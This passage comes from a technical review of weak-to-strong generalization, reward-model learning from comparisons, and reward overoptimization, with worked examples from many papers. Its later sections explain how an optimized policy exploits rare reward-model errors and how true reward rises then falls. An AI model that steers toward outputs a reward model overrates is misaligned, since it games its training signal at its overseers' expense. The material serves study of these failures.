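The student copies all of the supervisor's errors that it can represent, and no others. The last term, |f outside|², is the error that would remain even if the student were trained on correct labels.

A developer can't observe e but can measure the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels it trained on. The misfit equals |f outside + e outside|². If the student can represent the truth, f outside is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues extend this result to any convex set of functions, guaranteeing that the gain is at least the misfit. The guarantee holds because the truth, the supervisor and the student form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least a right angle, so the squared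 distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain and the misfit matched closely.

Two equally accurate supervisors can have opposite effects on a student that can't represent the truth. In the two cases from Li and Cai with an average supervisor error of 5, the student's lowest possible error is 2, and the supervisors' error splits as follows.

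| | Supervisors' error inside the space | Supervisors' error outside the space | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly filtered | 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Mostly copied | 4 | 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 | −1 |

The misfit is also not always enough to determine which case applies. In another example from Li and Cai, the inputs contain three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. A supervisor labels every input with 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z, with a misfit of 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is less accurate than the supervisor. If the truth is −(u/2 + v), the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, a gain of 3. The inputs, labels, student and misfit are the same in both cases. Any procedure that uses no correct labels will therefore misjudge the sign of the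 gain at least half the time in one of the two cases.

A few correct labels can be enough to determine whether there is a gain. The number needed scales as the inverse square of the gain the developer wants to detect.

### Choosing among several supervisors

When several supervisors are available, weighting them by accuracy can be a poor choice, because the student inherits only the errors inside its own space. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 0.1 inside that space and 9.9 outside it, while supervisor B has an error of 1 inside and none outside, and their errors are uncorrelated. B's total error is a tenth of A's, so the most accurate combined label gives A a weight of 1/11 and B a weight of 10/11. The student then inherits an error of 0.83. With the weights swapped, it inherits only 0.09. Li and Cai prove that weighting by accuracy can be worse than the best weighting by an arbitrarily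 large factor.

Picking the supervisor with the largest gain doesn't work either, because a very poor supervisor can produce a large gain and still leave the student with a large error. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus the misfit is smallest. This difference is an upper bound on the student's error if the student can represent the truth, but calculating it requires knowing each supervisor's error.

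Finding good weights takes few correct labels. Li and Cai show that with m supervisors and n correct labels, the extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, regardless of how many features the student has. A few hundred labels may therefore be enough to weight ten supervisors, even if they are far too few to train the student directly. These results assume squared error and one linear learning rule for all supervisors, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

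Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. This is a problem for the projection account. If a larger student can represent more functions, it should be able to copy more of those mistakes, so lack of capacity can't explain the result. Other explanations concern how the student trains and what it has already learned.

### Regularization

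*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression on the same input features. The supervisor trains on noisy versions of the correct labels, and the student trains on the supervisor's outputs for new inputs. The paper proves that, in the proportional limit, the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's ridge penalty was too small.

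In the double descent example, where the squared signal is 1, a supervisor with 1.1 examples per dimension and no ridge has an excess error of 2.50, all of it from noise. Given unlimited labels from this supervisor and a ridge penalty λ, the student learns the supervisor's weights multiplied by c = 1/(1 + λ). Its excess error is

(1 − c)² + 2.5c²,

which is smallest at c = 0.29, where it equals 0.71. The student's error is less than a third of its supervisor's. But if the supervisor had used the best ridge penalty in the first place, its error would have been 0.35. The student has only partly repaired a fault in the supervisor's training.

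A student with useful pretraining can beat even a well-tuned supervisor. Moniri and Hassani model pretraining as a known direction along which the student's weights are barely penalized, while the ridge penalty applies in all other directions. A supervisor with four examples per dimension, a noise variance of 1 and the best ridge penalty has an excess error of 0.24. With a very strong penalty in the other directions, their formula gives the student an error of 0.09 if its known direction has an overlap of 0.98 with the truth. If the overlap is 0.89, the student's error is 0.25, slightly worse than the supervisor's.

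It is less clear whether weak supervision can change how fast the error falls with more data. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) found that a student with no ridge penalty and fewer examples than dimensions can learn better from a supervisor's labels than from correct ones. Directions that the student can't resolve act as noise, which a supervisor removes by ignoring them. The best supervisor also exaggerates the strongest directions, because the student tends to underestimate them. But constructing this supervisor requires knowing the true model, and even then, when the data's variances follow a power law, the error falls with the same exponent as it does with correct labels.

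Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student can have a better scaling exponent than its supervisor when both models use random features and a ridge penalty. If the supervisor is badly tuned and variance dominates its error, a suitable student can always improve on the supervisor's exponent. In some settings, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the supervisor's error does not shrink with more data. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student's exponent is never better than the supervisor's.

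### Early stopping

Gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones, so stopping early limits what the student copies, much as a ridge penalty does. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculated how much early stopping can achieve in a setup that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both networks have a fixed random first layer. The supervisor has few neurons but the best possible output weights. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the supervisor's outputs.

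Suppose the truth has a mean square of 1 and consists of patterns that the student learns at the same speed. Averaged over its possible first layers, the supervisor reproduces a fraction 1 − s of the truth. Its squared error is s, and it has two sources:

- The missing fraction contributes s².
- Spurious patterns caused by the supervisor's particular random neurons contribute s(1 − s).

If s is 0.01, these contributions are 0.0001 and 0.0099. The student learns the true patterns early and most of the spurious ones late. Stopping in between avoids almost all of the larger contribution but not the smaller one, so the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette proved that in their equations no stopping time gives an error below the square, whatever the target. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly.

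When the ground truth has several components, no single stopping time may suit them all. In one example, the supervisor's error falls as d⁻³, but the best student's falls as d⁻⁵ instead of d⁻⁶, because by the time the student has learned a small, complicated component, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes on the main one. In another example, the small component is too complicated for the supervisor to represent, so the student never learns it, and the supervisor's and student's errors both fall as 1/d.

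For networks with ReLU units, these results depend on an unproved assumption of Gaussian universality, although the predicted curves closely matched simulations with 8 to 28 input dimensions. The results are consistent with the finding that students can't improve the exponent of an optimally tuned supervisor, because the supervisor here is weak from having too few neurons, which no choice of output weights can make up for.

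### Learning new features

The features are fixed in all these models, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes them. Burns and colleagues got better student performance by fine-tuning the whole network than by training only the last layer.

The supervisor and the student may have learned different things. Moniri and Hassani give the example of a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both vocabulary and logical reasoning. In their model, the target is the sum of an easy function of one direction, with an information exponent of 1, and a hard function of another, with a higher exponent. A supervisor that takes one large-batch gradient step from random weights learns only the easy direction. The student has already learned the hard direction in pretraining. After one step on the supervisor's labels, its weights clearly overlap with both. Moniri and Hassani warn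 that much longer training on these labels could erase the hard direction, since the labels contain no information about it.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows a two-layer student network through full training on inputs that resemble simple images. Each input has three patches, two with information about the label and one with noise. The informative patches contain easy signals, hard signals or one of each. The supervisor is linear, so it does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. If these make up a tenth of the data, it mislabels at least 5% of all inputs. But it can correctly label inputs with one signal of each kind by relying on the easy signal, and from those labels the student learns the hard signal too.

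The rest of training depends on the amount of data. When examples are scarce, the student eventually fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, by memorizing the noise patches. This does little harm unless examples are very scarce, in which case it ruins the student's performance on new inputs. When examples are plentiful, the student's error on new inputs falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels, which it has in effect corrected. In simulations, training the student until it fitted every label brought its error back close to the supervisor's.

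Awano and Suzuki study how a student finds a hidden direction. Their true reward is a sum of functions for different tasks, each depending on one such direction. For every task, pretraining has given the student an s-dimensional subspace that contains the direction, but the student still has to find it there. The supervisor is a small network that has already learned one task.

The student needs about s^(3/2) examples, a number that doesn't depend on the full dimension d. Three features of the setup make this possible:

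- The student generates its own inputs, and nearly all of them lie in the task's subspace.
- Its weights start in the same subspace, with an overlap of about 1/√s instead of 1/√d.
- It transforms the supervisor's scores before training on them, which lowers the exponent to 2 for the even functions covered by the theorem.

With an exponent of 2, about s examples would normally be enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The extra factor of √s arises because occasional inputs outside the subspace force the student to take smaller steps.

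In the simulation, d is 1,024, s is 128 and the target is the fourth Hermite polynomial. This makes s^(3/2) about 1,450, while the corresponding quantity for ordinary one-pass training is about a billion. After 10,000 examples, the student's well-initialized neurons for the task had an overlap of about 0.95 with the hidden direction. With ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, the corresponding neurons had not converged after 20 million examples.

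The simulation also included a second task whose direction had an overlap of 0.3 with the first task's direction. The second task's neurons kept their direction under weak supervision, but under ordinary fine-tuning they moved towards the first task's direction and reached an overlap of about 0.8 with it, so the student lost much of what it knew about the second task. These neurons started closer to the first task's direction than the first task's own neurons did, with an overlap of 0.3 compared with about 0.09, and the pull towards that direction grows as the cube of the overlap.

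The two students differed in more than the accuracy of their labels. The weakly supervised student had better-chosen inputs and transformed labels, while the other trained on random inputs from the whole space and on untransformed labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that weak labels cause less forgetting than correct ones, and the analysis gives no reason to think correct labels would do worse on the same inputs. The supervisor's errors also limit how closely the student can match the task's direction. The student surpasses its supervisor by retaining other abilities, whereas Burns and colleagues measured whether a student outperformed its supervisor on the task the supervisor had labelled. The theorem covers only the first layer. Awano and Suzuki note that a standard way of training the second layer on the supervisor's scores would shrink the output weights of every other task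 towards zero.

### Evidence from language models

In research on distillation, "teacher hacking" means that a student keeps getting closer to an imperfect teacher's outputs while getting further from the truth. The theories of early stopping and label correction both predict it late in training, and Burns and colleagues observed it in their experiments. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. It was therefore learning the supervisor's general labelling patterns, not memorizing individual labels.

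Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on reward modelling and 15 more on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the best moment. These results support the mechanism and the rise and fall in accuracy, but they don't test whether the student's error can reach the square of the supervisor's.

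The evidence on misfit is similar. Charikar and colleagues point out that in the OpenAI experiments, the gain grew with the disagreement between student and supervisor, as their theorem suggests. The confidence term also worked mainly by reducing how often the student repeated the supervisor's mistakes. However, the exact identity applies to squared error and a convex set of functions, and the functions that a fully fine-tuned language model can represent don't form a convex set. The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied some of the errors.

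Li and Cai cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025) in which the gain depended both on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well the supervisor and student complemented each other. This result fits the projection account and the model of easy and hard directions equally well.

The evidence for Awano and Suzuki's mechanism is indirect. Burns and colleagues improved their results on reward modelling by first training the student on unlabelled text related to the task. Awano and Suzuki interpret this training as concentrating the student's inputs on the task's subspace. They also warn that it could pull neurons for other tasks into that subspace and so increase forgetting. They tested neither effect in a language model.

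*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the student started out better than its supervisor. The supervisor, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, scored 51.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The student, with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.7% before training and about 50% after being trained to match the supervisor's word probabilities on the student's own answers. The theory predicts this result for a student that can represent its supervisor and trains for long enough.

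The researchers then used only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the supervisor. For each piece of text, they calculated

log(probability after reinforcement learning) − log(probability before)

and used it as a reward for the student, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The subtraction removes the preferences that the small model had both before and after its training, including many of its limitations. If the small model was trained to the optimum under a similar penalty, the difference equals its original reward, up to scale and a constant for each question. The student's score rose to 63.1%. Another student, Qwen3-4B, started at 72.5%, far above the supervisor, and still improved to 77.6%.

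A weak model can thus provide a useful training signal even when it is a poor one to imitate. But the signal ultimately came from a program that checked answers to mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show that a student can learn from a supervisor who cannot tell which answers are right.

### When people and the model share errors

The gains measured with small language models as supervisors could overstate the gains from human supervision. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent in detail what people would say, because they learn from human text. In the projection account, human errors would then lie almost entirely inside the student's space, and the student would copy them. The student models in their experiments may have had no comparable representation of a small model's mistakes.

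A second difference is that the students had seen many human answers to similar tasks in pretraining, so fine-tuning may have needed only to bring out what they had already learned. Knowledge beyond what people have written down might be harder to bring out.

Some remedies also assume that the student's mistakes differ from the supervisor's. The confidence term strengthens the student's answers, which helps when they are better than the labels. But if the student had absorbed a common human misconception in pretraining, the term would reinforce it. A pretrained direction helps the ridge student only when it is close to the truth, and one that matched the supervisor's bias would preserve that bias.

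Adding more supervisors doesn't reveal an error that they all share. As Li and Cai point out, adding a function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so comparing supervisors can't reveal the change. A small misfit can mean either that the supervisor is right or that the student has copied the supervisor's mistakes.

Correct labels from another source, such as a later experiment, can expose a shared error, but only if they cover the inputs on which the error occurs. A type of input that makes up one in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of not appearing among 1,000 randomly chosen labeled cases.

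## Learning a reward model that will be optimised

A rare kind of output that never appears in the labelled data does little harm while it stays rare, but optimisation can make it common, because a policy trained for high scores produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. A low average error on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't show that the reward model is safe to optimise.

### The reward-tilted policy

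Developers rarely maximize the learned reward alone. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximize

average of r(y) under π − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where r(y) is the learned reward of output y. The KL divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average under π of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy follows in three steps:

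1. Define π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. Substituted into the objective, this leaves β·log Z − β·KL(π, π_β).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore π_β.

This is the reward-tilted policy. It has the form of the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with high reward in place of low energy, so β is a temperature and Z is a partition function.

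Exponential weighting makes rare errors in the reward model dangerous. Suppose all outputs are equally good, and the reward model is right about all of them except those in a region with reference probability 1 in 10,000. It overestimates the reward there by 10 times the temperature β. The region's weight in the tilted policy is then 0.0001·e¹⁰ = 2.2, while all other outputs together have a weight of 0.9999. The region therefore receives 2.2/3.2, or about 69%, of the policy's probability.

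| Overestimate, in units of β | Mean squared error on reference data, in units of β² | Region's share of the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.0064 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 69% |
| 12 | 0.0144 | 94% |

A reward model that was off by 0.1β on every output would also have a mean squared error of 0.01, but it could change the relative odds of two outputs by at most 22%. The average error doesn't distinguish the two reward models. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as enlarging the error. Halving β doubles an overestimate from five to ten, measured in units of β, and raises the region's share from 1.5% to 69%. Underestimates are less harmful here because they only make the policy avoid a region it seldom visited.

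### Separate temperatures for learning and deployment

The optimized policy will concentrate on high-reward outputs, so it makes sense to give these outputs more weight when training the reward model. Higuchi and colleagues analyse this idea in their single-index model, where an output is a Gaussian vector and its true reward is f(z), with z its component along the hidden direction. The function f is a polynomial with an upper limit, so the reward stays bounded above even for extreme outputs. The student is a two-layer network trained in two stages.

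In the first stage it looks for the hidden direction, and each example with score y has weight exp(y/β₁). Near the random start, this amounts to replacing the score by

y·exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

The powers of y transform the labels, which lowers the exponent governing the search from the information exponent to the generative exponent. For example, f = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 is minus the fourth Hermite polynomial and peaks at z = ±√3. Its square has a second-order Hermite term, so the y²/β₁ term lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. The number of examples needed then grows as β₁²·d instead of d³, up to logarithmic factors.

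If the temperature β₁ is too high, the weights become almost equal and the useful term shrinks. In this case, doubling β₁ quadruples the number of training examples needed. If β₁ is too low, a few high-scoring examples dominate training before the network has found the direction. Higuchi and colleagues prove that any fixed β₁ above a certain threshold works, and that the threshold doesn't grow with the dimension.

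In the second stage the directions stay fixed. The student fits its output weights by ridge regression, with example weights exp(y/β₂), and the developer deploys the tilted policy at the temperature β₂. This temperature can be much lower than β₁, because the network has already found the direction. The standard of comparison is an ideal policy that tilts by the true reward at a target temperature β\*. For low temperatures, the bound on the lost reward has three parts:

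- Deploying at the wrong temperature costs about half the difference between β₂ and β\*, if the reward has an ordinary rounded peak.
- The analysis cuts off extreme outputs, which adds a term proportional to β₂.
- Errors in the learned reward cost at most a constant times C·[β₂^(−7/4)·(1/N + ε) + β₂^(−11/8)·n^(−1/4)]. Here N is the number of neurons, ε is how far their overlap with the true direction falls short of 1, and n is the number of examples in the second stage.

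The factor C measures how well the weighted training data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. It is 1 if the data and the policies match perfectly. In the rare-region example, the corresponding quantity for the learned policy is 69.

The third part limits how low the temperature can go. Halving β₂ without loosening the bound takes about 45 (2^5.5) times as many examples and a network more than three times as wide, even if C stays the same. Higuchi and colleagues call a temperature admissible if this part stays below a chosen tolerance. If the target temperature is admissible, the developer should use it. Otherwise the best choice is the admissible temperature with the smallest loss from the other two parts. More data and wider networks enlarge the admissible range, but a developer couldn't calculate that range for a real system, because the theory assumes a known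 upper limit on C.

Weights based on observed scores are also an idealization, because a developer is more likely to take them from an earlier, imperfect reward model. The bound then gets worse by a factor that depends on how sharply this proxy concentrates the weights. If the network's learned directions span ten dimensions, halving the temperature takes up to 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) times as many examples to keep the same guarantee. If the proxy has a single rounded peak inside the allowed region, it takes 512 times as many.

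The rare region shows why. About ten of the 100,000 reference examples fall in it, and a proxy with the ten-unit error gives those ten 69% of the total weight, so the weighted dataset is only as informative as about 21 equally weighted examples. The ten examples have their own scores, which could reveal the proxy's mistake, but little information remains about anything outside the region.

### Rewards from pairwise comparisons

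People find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each a score, so most reward models learn from comparisons. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

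A score difference of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding a constant to every score for the same prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so only score differences can be learned from comparisons. The constant doesn't affect the tilted policy either, because it cancels in Z.

By the same formula, even a small error can be dangerous. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a penalty strength of β = 0.05 in its language-model experiments, so ten temperature units equal a score difference of 0.5. A reward model makes an error of this size if it predicts that an answer will win 62% of comparisons when it wins half. If training reaches the tilted policy, that error is enough for a region that started with 1 in 10,000 of the probability to end up with most of it.

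A reward model's features are usually a language model's last internal representation of the prompt and answer. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. This is a teacher-student model with noisy labels, and the label is most random when the two answers are about equally good.

In high dimensions, a maximum likelihood fit may not exist. If some weight vector gets every comparison right, making it longer always improves the fit, so no finite weights are best. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that for Gaussian features the fit abruptly stops existing when the ratio of features to examples passes a threshold that depends on the strength of the signal. With random labels, the fit exists only above two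 examples per feature. Clearer preferences are easier to fit perfectly, so they raise the number of examples needed per feature. Penalising long weight vectors ensures that a fit exists, but the penalty then has to be chosen.

When the fit exists, it exaggerates. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, studied a case with five examples per feature in which most outcomes were fairly predictable. The fitted weights were on average 1.5 times too large, and their random spread was 4.75 where classical statistics predicts 2.66. In the same units, the true weights had a root-mean-square size of 5. The fitted vector's overlap with the truth is therefore

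R = 1.5·5/√((1.5·5)² + 4.75²) = 0.84,

so the reward model ranks about 18% of random pairs in the wrong order.

For a reward model, the exaggerated scale matters as well as the direction. Multiplying every reward by 1.5 has the same effect on the tilted policy as dividing the temperature by 1.5. If the features are Gaussian with equal variances under the reference policy, tilting moves their mean along the fitted weight vector. The learned reward then rises 2.1 times as much as the true reward. Sur and Candès give a method for estimating the signal strength from the data, which a developer could use to correct the scale. That would reduce the factor to 1.4, and the remaining error comes from the fitted weight vector's direction.

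Five comparisons per feature is a realistic amount of data. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion one, so this ratio would require about 20,000 and 41,000 comparisons. But the formulas assume that the features stay fixed, and developers usually fine-tune the whole network, which changes them.

### When no single score fits

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per answer explains all the comparisons. With 20 answers there are 190 pairs, so the model has to reproduce 190 probabilities with 19 independent score differences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether this is possible. Some set of scores fits exactly if, for every three answers A, B and C, the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A sum to zero.

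People's preferences can fail this test even when they agree on an order. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The scores then differ by 1 at each step, so A should beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, no score can reproduce all three percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that, when preferences and scores are bounded, the average squared failure of the test limits how well any score can predict the comparisons, regardless of the network's size.

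Their results concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the tilting formula and treats β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the score of output y. It therefore makes the same assumption as an explicit reward model.

Cycles are a more serious failure, and pooling different people's judgements can produce them even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of the labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the dataset contains all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If it contains no comparisons of C with A, the reward model learns odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. Its scores then imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, although most labellers prefer C. At a temperature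 of 0.1, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of A over C by 4¹⁰, about a million.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general rule behind this example. Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A synthetic test used two sets of preferences with the same closest scores, which fitted one set exactly but not the other. Training converged to those scores in both cases. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the scores fitted exactly and 6.6 when they did not. According to the paper, the Bradley-Terry model is correct if the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently of each other, but suspect if,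 as is common, someone makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

It is less clear how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, under two models of how people rank them. One makes all rankings equally likely, which is unrealistic. In the other, the Luce model, the population obeys Bradley-Terry exactly, so cycles arise only because the number of labellers is limited. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a score would fail on data from a very large population.

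Pairwise data can also hide disagreement. If half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it does if all six rankings are equally common. In the divided population, B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, but the pairwise results are the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying types of labellers in general requires rankings of at least three answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a pooled reward model applies a hidden voting rule, which depends on who labels and which pairs they see.

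One alternative is to fit several scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for the preferences of language models, which developers also use as labellers. It attributes inconsistencies in those preferences to a mixture of consistent orderings. On synthetic data, its method recovered up to four orderings but became less reliable with five. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that can represent cyclic preferences because they give each answer a vector instead of a number. With cyclic preferences, there is no single reward to put into the tilting formula, so the developer has to decide what counts as the best policy. One proposal treats the choice as a game between two policies.

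### Tests on real reward models

The most directly tested prediction is that a reward model's accuracy depends on how well its training comparisons cover the outputs that matter. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of this coverage, called connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs but differ widely on the test outputs. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B, and tested every model on outputs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

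| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the least accurate reward models, despite large margins (differences between the learned scores of two answers). Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship. The test outputs also came from a fixed collection, whereas an optimised policy would have moved towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

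Ackermann and colleagues optimized a policy. They argue that when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its best fit depends on the policy, so even unlimited data from the original policy gives the wrong reward once the policy has changed. They therefore retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. On a summarization task with Pythia 1B, a small open model, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 63% with standard training to 74% with their method. Larger models also improved.

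These gains are weak evidence for reweighting, because the weights were almost equal. To reduce noise, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair of answers that had become e¹⁰⁰ times more likely counted only about 10% more. At each stage, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training and 67.5% with the KL change alone. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three.

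*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) provides further evidence that the shift in outputs matters. In its experiments, repeatedly adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers, without new preference labels, sped up training and improved results on a separate test set.

No one appears to have tested the quantitative predictions of Higuchi and colleagues on a language model, including the lower exponent, the threshold for β₁ and the growth in data as β₂ falls. Their student also learns from numerical scores, so someone would first need to extend the results to comparisons. The predictions of Sur and Candès would be easier to check. An experimenter could train a linear reward model on comparisons labelled by a known reward, vary the number of comparisons per feature, and measure how much larger in magnitude the fitted weights are than the true ones.

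## Optimising against an imperfect reward or judge

As a policy moves away from its reference model, its learned reward keeps rising. The true reward may rise with it, level off, or rise and then fall. Researchers call the last case overoptimization. Which of these happens depends on the shape of the error in the learned reward, and a few Gaussian models are simple enough to show how.

### Linear rewards never turn down

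Suppose the reference policy's output y is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The true reward is w\*·y and the learned reward is w·y, where w\* and w are unit vectors with overlap R. Each reward then has a standard deviation of 1, the unit used below.

1. The reward-tilted policy multiplies the Gaussian density by exp(w·y/β). The result is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by w/β.
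2. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, here 1/(2β²).
3. The average learned reward is 1/β, or √(2KL), and the average true reward is w\*·w/β. Therefore

true reward = R·√(2KL).

If R is positive, the true reward rises for as long as optimization continues, so this model can't produce overoptimization. At R = 0.5, the learned reward rises twice as much as the true reward.

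The same holds for best-of-k sampling (usually written best-of-n), in which the system draws k outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The largest of 100 standard Gaussian numbers is 2.51 on average, so choosing from 100 samples at R = 0.5 raises the true reward by about 1.25 standard deviations. With a perfect reward model, six samples would give the same gain.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the square root is also an upper limit. No policy can gain more than √(2KL) standard deviations of a Gaussian reward, and the result extends to any reward with similarly light tails. For best-of-k, researchers usually take the KL divergence to be log k − (k − 1)/k. At k = 100 this gives 3.6 nats (natural-log units), which limits the gain to 2.69 standard deviations. But the formula is only an upper bound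 on the divergence. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the formula grows without limit while the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plausibly defends the assumption of linear rewards by arguing that many reward models are a single linear layer on top of a language model. It places the reward model's errors in feature directions that don't affect the true reward. In the Gaussian model, such errors lower R and so slow the gain. Even large errors of this kind never reverse the gain, so any decline must have another cause.

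### Curvature produces a peak

A small change to the true reward is enough. Let z and u be two independent features of an output, both standard Gaussian under the reference policy. The learned reward is z + u and the true reward is z − cu². For example, z could be an answer's accuracy and u its length relative to the usual. The learned reward then increases with every extra word, while people dislike answers that are much longer or shorter than usual.

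Tilting moves the average of both features from 0 to 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/β². With D = √KL, the average of z is therefore D, and the average of u² rises from 1 to 1 + D². Compared with the reference policy,

gain in true reward = D − cD².

The gain peaks at D = 1/(2c) and is gone at twice that distance. For c = 0.1:

| D | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward |
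|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | 24 | −2.4 |

Testing on reference outputs would give almost no warning that the true reward will fall. The correlation between learned and true reward on these outputs is 0.70, compared with 0.71 if c were zero, in which case the true reward would never fall. A developer who knew c could stop at the peak of the true reward by setting the temperature to 2c, but c is hard to estimate because it mainly affects outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

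In this model, the true reward also peaks under best-of-k sampling, though reaching the peak may take impractically many samples. At c = 0.1 it would take hundreds of billions. At c = 0.5 the true reward is highest with 10 samples, and the gain disappears at roughly 600.

### The curves measured in 2022 and later

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-family policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. The true reward, in this sense, rose and then fell. They fitted it with

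best-of-k: D·(A − B·D)

reinforcement learning: D·(A − B·log D),

where A and B depend on the reward model.

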